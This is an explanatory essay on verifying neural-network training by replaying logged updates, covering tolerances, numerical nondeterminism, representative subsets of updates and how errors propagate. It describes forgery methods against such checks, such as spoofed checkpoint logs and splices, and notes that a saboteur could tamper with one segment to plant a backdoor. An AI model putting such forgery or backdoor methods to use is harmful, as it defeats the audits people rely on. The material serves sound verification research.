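# Choosing the smallest set of training updates that verifies a whole training run, and why the problem is open

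## How a training run is checked by replaying its updates

Training verification is the task of checking that a neural network came out of the training run its developer describes. Training consists of many thousands of small changes to the numbers inside the network. If the developer keeps records along the way, an outsider can recompute any of those changes and compare the results. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a formal scheme, but recomputing every change takes about as much computation as the original training. Checking only a small selection of changes would avoid most of that computation, if their correctness guaranteed the correctness of all the others. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) called such a selection a representative subset and left open how to find one. The problem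 depends on what it means to check a single change, which is hard to define because computers seldom repeat a training step exactly.

### Weights, steps and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, which researchers write together as W. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 270,000 of them; large language models have hundreds of billions. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers on training examples lie from the right ones. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving every weight a little way against its entry therefore lowers the loss. In the basic method, stochastic gradient descent, one step takes the weights from Wₜ to

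Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η∇L(Wₜ),

where the learning rate η sets how far they move.

Each step computes the gradient on a batch, a small random sample of the training examples. One full pass through the examples is an epoch. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images, using batches of 128 images. Each epoch took 390 steps, so their 200 epochs took 78,000 steps.

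Most current optimisers carry more than the weights from one step to the next. An optimiser with momentum moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients instead of only the latest one, so anyone who restarts such a run from Wₜ without that average will get a different Wₜ₊₁. These extra quantities are called the optimiser state. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run at some moment, and it must include the optimiser state for training to resume exactly. Given a complete checkpoint, the next batches and the settings, the rest of the run doesn't depend on anything earlier, so a checker can start in the middle. Each check covers one update, meaning the change in the weights over one step or over the k steps between two saved checkpoints.

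Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind. One is resolving ownership disputes, since someone who steals a model can claim to have trained it, and the real owner would want evidence that the claim is false. The other is checking outsourced training, where a company uses other people's machines and some could return wrong results because they are faulty or their operators cheat. A regulator who receives a developer's statement about the data or computation behind a model is in a similar position to that company, but has less access.

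### What goes into the log, and how replay works

The prover is the party that trained the model, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. In proof-of-learning, the prover keeps a training log, which Jia and colleagues call a proof. The log contains the weights at every k-th step, the list of examples in each batch, and the settings, such as the network's architecture, the optimiser and the learning rate at each step. It also contains a cryptographic hash of the training examples, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. If the optimiser has a state, the log needs to include that too.

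The choice of k depends mostly on storage. At four bytes per weight, one copy of ResNet-20 takes about a megabyte, so a log with k = 1 would take about 84 gigabytes. Saving one checkpoint per epoch reduces this to a little over 200 megabytes, and developers commonly save that often anyway so they can resume after a crash.

Before any dispute arises, the prover commits to the log by encrypting it with the verifier's public key, signing it, and publishing the signature with a timestamp or in a public ledger. A thief who later obtains the log then cannot claim to have had it first, and the prover cannot rewrite it after learning which updates the verifier wants to see. The hashes of the data let a prover withhold private examples until the verifier asks for them, while preventing the prover from making up a dataset later to fit the log. A prover can still commit to a false log, which the verifier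 can detect only by replaying updates.

The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the prover claims these were random, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare each layer's weights with the distribution the prover named. The test can detect even brief training. In the experiments with ResNet-20, the weights failed it after about seven training steps on average, when the network classified 10.5% of images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own log.

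To replay an update, the verifier loads the logged weights Wₜ, checks the hashes of the next k batches, runs k training steps on them with the logged settings, and compares the resulting weights, W′ₜ₊ₖ, with the logged Wₜ₊ₖ. Each replayed step takes as much computation as a training step. A run of T steps contains T/k updates of k steps each, so a full replay takes T steps regardless of how the prover spaced the checkpoints. Because every update has its own logged starting point, the verifier can replay many at once and finish sooner than the original run did, with the same total computation.

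Jia and colleagues reduced the verifier's computation by having it replay only the few largest updates in each epoch. If it replays one single-step update per epoch, it repeats 200 of the 78,000 steps, or about 0.26%. But those 200 steps would still expose about 40% of the prover's training images, according to their formula for the expected share of examples that the verifier must see.

For ownership disputes, a log must also take a lot of computation to fabricate, and the scheme relies on the difficulty of running training backwards. A thief who knows the final weights could try to solve for the weights one step earlier, then the ones before those, and so on back to a plausible random start. Each attempted solution requires at least one gradient computation, so working backwards should take at least as much computation as training forwards. Jia and colleagues conjectured this and supported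 it with experiments. Fang and colleagues later asked what it would take to prove that nobody who knows the final weights can produce a valid log with less computation than honest training, and found that the question leads to unsolved problems in learning theory.

### Why an honest replay misses

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A gradient is a sum of very many terms. Graphics processors (GPUs) compute these terms in parallel, and fast implementations often add each one to the running total as soon as it is ready, in an order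 that varies from run to run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that this problem arises mainly in the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes the gradient.

Fixing the random seed does not remove this numerical noise, because a seed controls the deliberate random choices in training, such as how the data is shuffled, but not the order in which a GPU adds numbers. AMD's guide *Determinism and reproducibility* accordingly treats seeded runs, which add little overhead, as a separate goal from bitwise determinism, where every bit of the result repeats. The same kind of noise can appear when people use language models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes models that answer the same question differently even when the software always picks the most probable next word.

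To judge how much this matters over a whole run, Jia and colleagues divided the error of each replay by a reference distance, because a raw distance between two sets of weights means little. The reference was the distance between two models trained with the same architecture and data, but with different random initial weights and batch order. An error of 1 therefore means that the replayed weights are as far from the original as those two models are from each other. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm), replaying single steps gave a largest error of about 0.001. Replaying the whole run in one go, from the same initial weights and with the same batches in the same order, gave an error of 0.955.

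Rounding and similar low-level effects had thus moved the second run almost as far from the first as a fresh start would have. This is why training is checked in short stretches, each starting from the logged weights. A stretch can be longer than one step, since the error stayed well below 1 with one checkpoint per epoch.

### The tolerance and how to set it

Since honest replays miss, the verifier has to allow for some error. An update is valid if

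‖Wₜ₊ₖ − W′ₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is the tolerance, the largest difference that the verifier is willing to put down to numerical noise. Both sets of weights come from the same Wₜ, so the difference between them is also the difference between the logged update and the replayed one. The definition takes the logged starting weights as given. An update can be perfectly valid and start from weights that no training ever produced.

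Jia and colleagues asked for a tolerance δ above the largest error of an honest replay and below the reference distance. For single steps of ResNet-20, that allows any value between 0.001 and 1. A verifier that sets δ too low rejects honest provers, and one that sets it too high can accept forgeries, as in an attack by Zhang and colleagues that Fang and colleagues re-examined. The forger draws a straight line from invented starting weights to the stolen final weights and places false checkpoints along it, each much closer to the next than δ. The forger also alters the training examples so that real training steps on them hardly move the weights. The replay then stays close to Wₜ. The false Wₜ₊ₖ is also close to Wₜ, so the two are within δ of each other and the update passes, although no training step produced it. Zhang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes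 of image, with k = 100 and δ = 0.1. When Fang and colleagues cut both k and δ by a factor of ten, the attack stopped working.

A smaller k therefore helps, but the verifier still has to choose δ. Fang and colleagues assume that every honest run has a bound δ such that replaying any step t, with the same data and settings, lands within δ of the logged Wₜ₊₁. They call this the reproducibility assumption. An honest prover will pass if the verifier uses that bound, but the assumption doesn't specify how small the bound can be.

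They also proved that a best tolerance δ exists for any acceptance rate τ the verifier chooses. If one honest step from Wₜ is repeated many times, noise scatters the resulting updates around their average. F(r) is the share of these updates that fall within distance r of the average. It is zero at r = 0 and approaches 1 as r grows. If no share of the updates lies at exactly the same distance from the average, F rises without jumps, so it must equal τ at some radius. The smallest such radius is the tightest tolerance that still accepts that share of honest updates. For a single weight and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the textbook calculation gives δ ≈ 2.58σ for 99% acceptance. The proof extends to the other usual ways of measuring distance between weights.

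Nobody knows how to compute this radius for a real network. The calculation needs F, which depends on the prover's hardware and software libraries and may also differ from step to step as the weights and settings change. Jia and colleagues modelled the noise as independent and identically distributed across steps, which would justify one fixed δ for the whole run. Fang and colleagues consider that an oversimplification and showed that a constant tolerance can be loose enough to exploit. The proof centres the ball on the average honest update, but in practice a verifier who replays once has only a second noisy result to compare with the prover's. If the two results are independent and normally distributed, their difference has √2 times the spread of either.

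Setting the tolerance by repeating steps and measuring the noise is nearly hopeless, because almost every honest update must pass for a long log to pass. Suppose the verifier replays all 78,000 steps, the errors are independent, and an honest log should pass 99% of the time. The verifier can then reject at most about one honest update in eight million. Without a theory of the noise, finding a tolerance that rejects so few would take millions of repetitions of a step that the verifier wanted to replay only once.

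If the verifier knows how forged updates are distributed, it can also set an upper limit on δ, the largest value that keeps false acceptances below a chosen rate. If this upper limit is below the lower one, no tolerance satisfies both limits. But a forger chooses updates to suit the verifier's rule, so it is hard to see how the verifier could know their distribution.

Fang and colleagues offered a better rule of thumb, which ties the tolerance to the size of the update. If g is the logged update and g′ is the replayed one, the rule requires ‖g − g′‖ to be smaller than both ‖g‖ and ‖g′‖. The difference is then the shortest side of the triangle it forms with the two updates, so their directions cannot differ by more than 60 degrees. Zhang's forged updates fail this test because replaying them barely changes the model's weights, which makes g′ close to zero. The rule stopped every attack that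 Fang and colleagues tried it on, including their own. They could not prove it optimal, and they list constructing an optimal rule as an open problem.

### Valid steps and the end point

If a verifier replays every update in a log and accepts each one within a tolerance of 0.001 of the reference distance, each logged step may still be off by up to that amount. If the deviations all point the same way, a thousand of them can add up to 1000 × 0.001 = 1 reference distance. The final weights can then be as far from the result of exact training as an independently trained model's weights are, even though every update passed the check.

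Honest noise, by contrast, varies in direction from step to step. If those directions are random and independent, the total deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 0.03 after a thousand steps and 0.28 after 78,000. Jia and colleagues measured a much larger error of 0.955 over the full run, which suggests that training enlarges small differences. Two runs with slightly different weights compute slightly different gradients, which can drive the weights further apart. The total error can then exceed even the sum of the sizes of the individual deviations.

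A dishonest prover can choose the deviations, so the verifier has to assume the worst case. A thief could in principle use the tolerance to steer a fresh run towards stolen weights over a thousand steps, computing a thousand gradients where the owner computed 78,000. A regulator who wants to know whether the declared data produced the model faces the same problem. Full replay with a tolerance of δ establishes that each logged state follows from the previous one to within δ, but not that the declared start, data and settings lead to the declared end. Replaying some of the updates cannot prove more than replaying all of them, so this limit also applies to any representative subset.

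### Training without noise

Without noise, replaying an honest run would reproduce its weights exactly, and this difficulty would disappear. The tolerance could be zero, and a chain of exact matches from verified starting weights would lead to only one set of final weights. Logs could also be smaller, because they could store hashes of checkpoints instead of the checkpoints themselves. Jia and colleagues considered this but abandoned it because a replay that differs in the last digit of one weight produces an entirely different hash.

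Jia and colleagues concluded that a verifier could not reproduce an entire run with the tools available in 2021. Switching on the deterministic operations in PyTorch, the software library they used, lowered the whole-run error for ResNet-20 from 0.955 to 0.569 but made no difference for the larger ResNet-50. It also slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. They thought that counter-based random number generators, which work from the seed alone, might remove most or all of the noise.

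That conclusion no longer holds. Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023) announced *Levanter*, a Stanford codebase for training language models in which the same configuration always gives the same result, down to the bit, even if the run stops partway and resumes. By 2026 the debate was about how much time this reproducibility adds. Published figures vary widely, largely because researchers timed different things.

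Several of them concern only attention, which a language model uses to relate each word of a text to the others. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation, loses up to 37.9% of its throughput because the processor has to wait to add each term in order. Better scheduling of the additions made the pass up to 1.28 times faster. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports smaller slowdowns, with the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and its successor taking 24% and 19% longer than the ordinary ones. Its own method uses a sum that comes out the same in any order, so the processor can add terms without waiting.

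Attention is only part of a training step, and the slowdown from determinism can be close to zero over the whole step. With the *FoldAttention* method, a training step for a language model with a billion weights took within 0.5% of the time of the nondeterministic version. Three separate runs of 2,000 steps ended with bit-for-bit identical weights. Each run used only about 32 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while commercial models train on trillions. *DeepSeek-V4*, which covers training at that larger scale, describes deterministic operations throughout training and calls their overhead minimal, but gives no percentage. For attention, DeepSeek's engineers gave each processing unit its own buffer for partial sums and had a later operation add up the buffers in a fixed order.

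Reinforcement learning adds further overhead because the model generates text during training and learns from it, so the generating software must also be deterministic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version of such software and 34.35% for LMSYS's own. *Native Interaction Models* (2026), a set of technical notes on a later Thinking Machines system, puts the end-to-end overhead of exact agreement between training and generation below 5%. That figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with the downward trend. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproduction of large models a tractable engineering problem, and describes the remaining question as which parts of the process need it to meet a given governance requirement, and at what cost.

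Current evidence suggests that a prover who plans for determinism can train with little or no numerical noise by adding a few per cent to the training time, or perhaps less. To benefit, the verifier has to run the same software on matching hardware, since exact agreement across different types of GPU is a separate and harder problem. If the prover did not plan for determinism, the verifier can only check the log within a tolerance. Determinism does not reduce the computation needed for replay, because repeating 78,000 steps takes 78,000 gradient computations whether the verifier compares the results within δ or bit by bit.

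## What a representative subset is

A verifier who lacks the resources for a full replay can either make each update less work to replay or replay fewer updates. However, *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a log as valid only if every update in it is valid, so a verifier who skips updates needs a reason to believe that the skipped ones are valid too. A representative subset should supply that reason.

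### The definition, the lemma and the assumption

Fang and colleagues write gᵢ for the i-th logged update, g′ᵢ for the verifier's replay of it, and δᵢ for the tolerance at that step. In their Definition 4, a subset S of the updates g₁, …, g_T is representative of the training process if it meets this condition:

if ‖gᵢ − g′ᵢ‖ > δᵢ for any gᵢ in the log, then ‖gⱼ − g′ⱼ‖ > δⱼ for at least one gⱼ in S.

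If any update in the log is invalid, S contains at least one invalid update. S does not have to contain every invalid update, and the ones it contains need not have caused the others.

Their Lemma 4 is that verifying S is equivalent to verifying all the updates. If every update in S passes, the whole log is valid, because by definition S would contain an invalid update if the log had one anywhere. If an update in S fails, the log is invalid and a full replay would also have rejected it, because that update belongs to the log. The lemma follows directly from the definition. It applies to any subset that the verifier knows to be representative, but it doesn't help the verifier recognise one.

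The set of all T updates is representative of itself, but replaying it saves no computation. Assumption 2 in the same paper is that every log of T updates also has a representative subset with fewer than T members. Fang and colleagues also require that choosing and replaying the subset together take less computation than replaying everything. They did not prove the assumption, but stated it because Jia and colleagues had implicitly relied on it when they proposed to replay only the largest updates.

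They infer from the definition that a good selection method has to consider how updates relate to one another, since the chosen updates must provide information about the rest. The top-Q rule considers only the size of each update, and they defeated it with forged logs in which only the five largest updates of every epoch were valid. They leave three questions open: how to select updates that represent a training process, what properties make those updates more important than the others, and how this connects to the optimisation algorithms used for deep networks.

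The paper does not apply the definition to an example. The analysis below does, and its conclusions do not come from the paper. The main conclusion is that the definition could mean either that the subset has to work for one particular log or that it has to work for every log a prover might submit.

### One log of six updates

The definition restricts S only if the log contains an invalid update. If a log has six updates and all of them are valid, every subset qualifies. This includes the empty subset, so by Lemma 4 a verifier who replays no updates has verified the log.

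Suppose that update 4 is invalid and the other five are valid. A subset is representative if and only if it contains update 4, so the smallest is {4}. If updates 2 and 5 are the invalid ones instead, {2} and {5} are both smallest representative subsets.

The smallest representative subset of one fixed log therefore has at most one member. Assumption 2 doesn't need to be assumed, because it is true of every log with at least two updates. Lemma 4 still holds, but the verifier can't apply it without already having the verdict. To choose the empty set, it must know that all six updates are valid, and to choose {4}, it must know that update 4 is invalid.

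The concept of a certificate, from the theory of Boolean functions (functions of zeros and ones), shows what is missing. A certificate is a set of positions whose bits determine the function's value whatever the other bits are. Suppose a log of six updates is written as a string of bits, with 1 for an invalid update and 0 for a valid one. The OR of these bits is 1 exactly when the log contains an invalid update. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (Ben-David, Hatami and Tal, 2016) notes that when an OR equals 1, a certificate of one bit is enough, such as the fourth bit in the log 000100. For the log 000000, the certificate must include all six bits, because any bit left out might be a 1.

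A single replay can thus prove a log invalid, but proving this log valid takes six replays. For an honest log, the empty set satisfies the definition but provides no evidence. To serve as evidence, a subset must be chosen without knowing where the 1s are.

### Every log the prover might submit

In the useful sense of "representative", the subset is chosen in advance and must work for every log that might arrive. The fault pattern of a log is the set of positions at which its updates are invalid: {4} for the log 000100, and {2, 5} for 010010. A subset is representative for all possible logs exactly if it shares at least one position with every possible nonempty fault pattern. Every invalid log then fails at least one replay, whereas a log whose fault pattern shares no position with the subset would pass them all.

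A hitting set is a set that shares at least one element with every set in a collection. Finding the smallest one is a well-known problem and is computationally hard in general. Ben-David and colleagues explain why the smallest certificate is also a smallest hitting set for the sensitive blocks, which are groups of bits that change the function's value when flipped together. A certificate that missed such a block would be consistent with both values. If we start from the log 000000 and allow only the flips that a prover's faults could cause, the sensitive blocks are the possible fault patterns. Their paper does not extend the argument from Boolean functions to training logs, but the same argument applies unchanged. Their lower bound also applies. If k of the patterns have no positions in common with one another, a hitting set needs at least k members, one for each.

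Suppose any update can be invalid on its own. The possible patterns then include {1}, {2}, and so on through {6}, and only the whole log includes an update from every pattern. If the verifier skips update 4, it will accept a log whose only fault is there. In the ResNet-20 run, after 77,999 successful replays, the verifier still would not know whether the one remaining update was valid. On this reading, Assumption 2 is false whenever isolated faults are possible.

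Isolated faults are possible, as shown by the splices that Jia and colleagues built, each of which joins two honestly computed stretches by a single jump. Such faults also appear in tests of newer schemes. To test *OVIG*, a system for checking training that a company has outsourced, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) prepared logs of 1,000 intervals and tampered with 200 chosen at random. Their verifier rejected all 200 and accepted the other 800, even though the tampered intervals were scattered among them.

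A replay starts from the logged weights without checking whether they are correct. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequence for its own scheme, which divides the fine-tuning of a model into blocks that a client can check separately. If a bad block is not checked, its committed results become the accepted starting point for neighbouring blocks, which still pass verification.

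Knowing that a dishonest log must contain many faults may not shrink a representative subset much. If the log has at least m invalid updates, and any m could be the invalid ones, the subset needs at least T − m + 1 members. A smaller subset would leave out m or more updates, and those could be the invalid ones. A subset of exactly T − m + 1 leaves out only m − 1, so it must contain at least one invalid update. For the six-update log and m = 3, this gives four replays. If at least a tenth of the updates in the ResNet-20 run must be invalid, the verifier still needs 78,000 − 7,800 + 1 = 70,201 replays. A verifier who accepts a small chance of missing the faults, rather than requiring certainty, needs far fewer replays, chosen at random.

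The verifier may also look at the log before choosing, as the top-Q rule does. If an inspection that takes little compute reliably rules out some fault patterns, the subset only has to include at least one faulty update from each pattern that remains. Choosing the updates one at a time doesn't help further if the verifier learns only whether each replayed update passed. As long as every replay passes, a fixed rule picks the same sequence of updates for all logs that looked alike at the inspection. If a log's faults all lie outside that sequence, every replay passes and the verifier misses them.

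### Faults that a few replays can expose

Small representative subsets do exist when faults cannot be isolated to some of the updates. For example, Su and colleagues describe a provider who saves compute by calculating with 16-bit numbers, then stores the results as the 32-bit numbers that the contract specifies. If the provider does this at every step, the only possible fault pattern includes every update in the log, so any single update is representative.

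This works only if each affected update exceeds the tolerance by itself, as it did in their tests. Their verifier compares gradients instead of weights, and for single-step intervals, lower precision typically produced differences 2,000 to 22,000 times the tolerance, depending on the model.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested two other faults that affect a whole run, on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The trainer either reversed the sign of randomly chosen gradient entries at every step or corrupted between 10% and 50% of the training examples. The verifier replayed ten segments of 50 steps from each run. Every replayed segment failed in all 810 runs, so one segment per run would have been enough.

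Detecting a fault that persists once it starts also takes only one replay. If the first invalid update is at position i, the fault pattern is {i, i + 1, …, T}. All such patterns contain T, so the last update alone is representative.

Nguyen and colleagues tested forgeries of this kind, but did not tailor their checks to catch them. The forger trained honestly for a while, then stopped and submitted copies of the last genuine checkpoint for the remaining steps. When the forger skipped the last tenth of training, replaying ten randomly chosen segments missed between 31% and 49% of the forged runs, depending on the network. Replaying the final segment would have exposed all of them, because the logged weights in a skipped segment do not change. That gives a relative error of 1, and the tolerances never exceeded 0.84.

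The tolerance can affect the fault pattern. In one segment of these experiments, the forger stopped after 35 of the 50 steps. The segment's error was 0.58, below that run's tolerance of 0.65, so it passed. It therefore counts as a valid update under the definition, and the fault pattern begins one segment later than the fraud.

Detecting skipped epochs takes a few more replays. Jin and colleagues give the example of a client who pays for three epochs over 100,000 samples and receives a model trained for one epoch on 50,000. A provider who has to submit a full-length log must fill the missing epochs with invented updates. If each epoch is either wholly genuine or wholly invented, the verifier needs to replay any one update from each epoch. The top-Q rule with Q = 1 selects such a subset, but so does taking the first update of each epoch, which requires no measurement.

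If the prover changes one training image and uses the changed version in every epoch, only the updates whose batches contain that image are invalid, about one in 390. Each epoch passes through the whole dataset once, so it includes one of these updates whichever image the prover changed. Replaying any single epoch, which takes about 390 replays, is therefore enough for the entire run, provided the tolerance is tight enough for one wrong image in a batch of 128 to make the update invalid.

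The table gives the size of the smallest representative subset under different assumptions about the faults, for the ResNet-20 run and for the six-update log divided into two epochs of three updates.

| Possible faults | A smallest representative subset | Six updates | 78,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | Any one update | 1 | 1 |
| Every update from some point on | The last update | 1 | 1 |
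| One or more whole epochs | One update per epoch | 2 | 200 |
| An unbroken run of at least 2 updates (six-update log) or 390 (ResNet-20) | Every 2nd or every 390th update | 3 | 200 |
| All batches with a certain altered example | All updates of one epoch | 3 | about 390 |
| Any half of the updates | Any half, plus one | 4 | 39,001 |
| Any single update | The whole log | 6 | 78,000 |

The smallest representative subset depends on which faults the verifier assumes are possible, and adding one kind of fault can greatly change its size. A verifier who expects only lower precision throughout the run needs to replay one update. If the same verifier also wants to rule out an isolated fault at any position, they need to replay all 78,000 updates in the log.

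Such assumptions are easiest to make about accidental faults. For example, a wrong precision setting usually applies to the whole run, and it does not depend on which updates the verifier will replay.

A provider who cheats to save money is also somewhat limited in which faults it can introduce. Su and colleagues consider a provider who leaves out one tenth of every batch. This saves about a tenth of the computation in each affected step, so to save a tenth of the whole run the provider must do it in every step, and replaying any one step would expose it. A provider content to save 1% can do it in any 7,800 of the 78,000 steps, so guaranteeing detection again takes 70,201 replays. A large saving doesn't always require many faults, since a splice avoids most of the training with one invalid update.

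Someone may sabotage a training run even if it saves them nothing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a saboteur might tamper with a single segment to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs.

A deliberate forger can also adapt to the subset. If the verifier always replays the last update, the forger can train honestly from the copied checkpoint for the last few updates. The last update is then valid, so checking it no longer catches the fault. Fang and colleagues assume that the forger knows the selection rule. Under that assumption, a small fixed subset is safe only if something prevents the forger from keeping all the faults outside it.

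### Random samples, influential updates and coresets

A representative subset of updates need not resemble the log, unlike a representative sample in statistics, which has roughly the same make-up as its population. If update 4 is the only invalid update in a log of six, the subset {4} is representative even though it contains no valid updates. A random sample of three updates from the same log would include update 4 only half the time, so random selection can miss a fault that the definition requires the verifier to find.

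A representative update is not necessarily an influential one, meaning one that changed the final model a great deal. An influential update may be valid, and replaying it may then reveal nothing about the others. An invalid update may be very small. In the forgeries that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the invented updates had a size of exactly zero, so ranking the updates from largest to smallest would have put them last.

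A coreset is a small selection of training examples, often with weights attached, on which training gives nearly the same result as on the full dataset. A verifier who trained on a coreset would learn nothing about the prover's log, because the resulting model might be as good as the prover's even if the log were forged. Conversely, the examples used in a representative subset of updates may be useless for training. When faults persist, that subset is the last update, and its 128 images would be too few to train a good classifier.

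## When an update is necessary for the final model

After defining a representative subset, Fang and colleagues claimed that selecting one is equivalent to finding updates that are "necessary for achieving the final model state", or that would not exist if the prover had computed earlier updates incorrectly. They did not prove this or define "necessary". The part about necessity fails for every reasonable meaning of the word, although some of it holds with an extra premise. It looks plausible because checking an update that had no influence on the final model seems a waste of computation.

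### Four meanings of "necessary"

An update was necessary if training without it would have ended differently. This definition doesn't specify what happens to the later updates. One option is to keep them as logged. The final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all the updates, so leaving one out would then shift the final weights by exactly the size of that update, and the largest updates would be the most necessary. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that works this way, called Amnesiac Machine Learning, which tries to make a model forget certain training examples by subtracting the updates they produced.

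But the later updates are gradients at weights that the run would no longer have reached. A fairer comparison leaves out the update and recomputes all the later ones from the changed weights, with the same batches and settings. "Ended differently" can then mean at least four things:

- In the exact sense, an update is necessary if the final weights would differ at all without it.
- In the tolerance sense, the final weights would have to differ by more than δ.
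- In the behavioural sense, the final model would have to give different answers.
- In the route sense, an update is necessary if no valid run without it ends at the same weights.

Almost every update is necessary in the exact sense, because even a tiny change usually affects the final weights. The subset would therefore not be much smaller than the log. The exact sense also requires deterministic training, because otherwise numerical noise alone would change the final weights. The tolerance sense has the same problem with noise unless δ is larger than the noise that accumulates over the rest of the run.

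### How an error reaches the final weights

Suppose that step t produces Wₜ₊₁ + e instead of Wₜ₊₁. The error e may be a mistake in the update, or it may be the whole update with its sign reversed, if the prover left the update out. Both versions of the run then continue with the same batches. If the gap between them is eₛ before a later step s, the gap after that step is

eₛ₊₁ = eₛ − η[∇Lₛ(Wₛ + eₛ) − ∇Lₛ(Wₛ)],

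where Lₛ is the loss on the batch for step s. The bracket is the change in the gradient across the gap. For a small gap, it is approximately Hₛeₛ, where Hₛ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. The entry in row i and column j of the Hessian is the rate at which the i-th entry of the gradient changes as the j-th weight increases. The gap after the step is therefore about (I − ηHₛ)eₛ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Repeating this for all the later steps gives the effect on the final weights:

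e_T ≈ (I − ηH_T₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηHₜ₊₂)(I − ηHₜ₊₁)e.

This reasoning is for plain stochastic gradient descent. With momentum, the gap also includes a difference in the optimiser state and the matrices are larger, but it still applies.

The product is easiest to understand along a direction that the Hessian only scales by a factor λ, which is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If λ stays constant, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, so n steps multiply it by (1 − ηλ)ⁿ. The table shows what happens to an error of size 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 and 20 steps left.

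| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Size of the error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 6.7 |

With a curvature of 5, the loss forms a steep valley, and both versions of the run move towards the same minimum. With a curvature of 0, the loss is flat, so the two versions get no closer. At −1, the loss forms a ridge, and they move apart. At 21, the valley is so steep that each step overshoots the minimum and lands higher on the other side.

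The size of an error when it occurs is a poor guide to its effect at the end of training. An error of 1 in the direction with curvature 5 shrinks to 0.000001, while an error of 0.001 in the direction with curvature 21 grows to 0.0067, about 7,000 times as large as the first. The same applies to leaving out a whole update, so the top-Q rule, which ranks updates by size, does not rank them by how necessary they are for the final model.

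Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, calculated how a small change in the starting weights affects the final weights of a real but tiny network with 4,810 weights, trained for 25 epochs to recognise handwritten digits. Changes in about 3,000 directions passed through training almost unaltered, as in the row for zero curvature. Training magnified changes in about 500 directions, some by orders of magnitude, and shrank changes in about 750.

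They also tested how large a change can be before the linear approximation fails. In a typical unaltered direction, the approximation held for every size they tried, from 0.001 to 1,000. In the most strongly magnified direction, it failed somewhere between 0.1 and 1. The formula is therefore more reliable for numerical noise than for a splice, where the jump between the two stretches can be as large as the distance between two unrelated models.

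Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, came close to testing whether a single update is necessary. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, changed one copy slightly, and trained both copies deterministically on the same batches. One change was to add a gradient from an extra batch, scaled to a chosen size. Apart from momentum, this amounts to inserting one more training step. Early in training, changing one weight was enough to make the copies diverge, but this sensitivity faded quickly. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, as it would if every step multiplied it by the same factor above 1, so the table's assumption of constant curvature is too simple for a whole run.

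### When different weights behave alike

The weights can change without changing the model's behaviour. If two neurons in the same layer swap places and keep their connections, the list of weights is different but the network computes the same function. An update could therefore be necessary to produce the exact weights without being necessary for any answer the model gives.

When Belrose and Scherlis moved the final weights along the directions that training leaves unaltered, the predictions for new images of digits hardly changed. For images of random noise, these directions affected the predictions about as much as the others did. Whether an update is necessary in the behavioural sense thus depends on the inputs used to test the model. A verifier who tests only ordinary inputs may dismiss an update that changes the response to unusual ones, such as one that plants a backdoor.

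*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) presents a method for predicting how a model would behave if its developer had left out certain training examples. The method gives each example i a number wᵢ and multiplies the example's gradient by 1 − wᵢ during training. Setting wᵢ to 0 leaves the gradient unchanged, as in ordinary training, and setting it to 1 removes the example. If each step uses a single example and no example appears twice, removing an example is the same as removing its update and recomputing all the later ones.

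Any measurement of the final model, such as its loss on a particular input, then becomes a function of these numbers:

f(w) = f(0) + Σ aᵢwᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + …

The coefficient aᵢ describes the effect of removing update i alone, to first order, and bᵢⱼ describes how the effects of removing updates i and j interact. The full list of coefficients would be far too long to store, so Gunn's method records how training responds to random combinations of all the wᵢ and estimates the needed sums from those records. Gunn proved that the predictions can be as accurate as desired under an assumption called stability, which is that the higher-order coefficients shrink fast enough.

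Gunn tested this on microgpt, a very small language model trained on one name at a time for 1,000 steps, using a slightly smoother version of the network and optimiser. The aim was to predict what the loss on the name "max" would have been if training had left out the 18 names containing the letter "x". Adding up the separate effects was not accurate enough, so the prediction needed the higher-order terms.

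Redundant updates are a problem for any attempt to list the necessary updates one by one. If two updates teach the model the same thing, leaving out either may change almost nothing, while leaving out both changes a lot, so neither is necessary alone but at least one is needed. The set of individually necessary updates can therefore be empty even though the model learned everything from the updates in the log.

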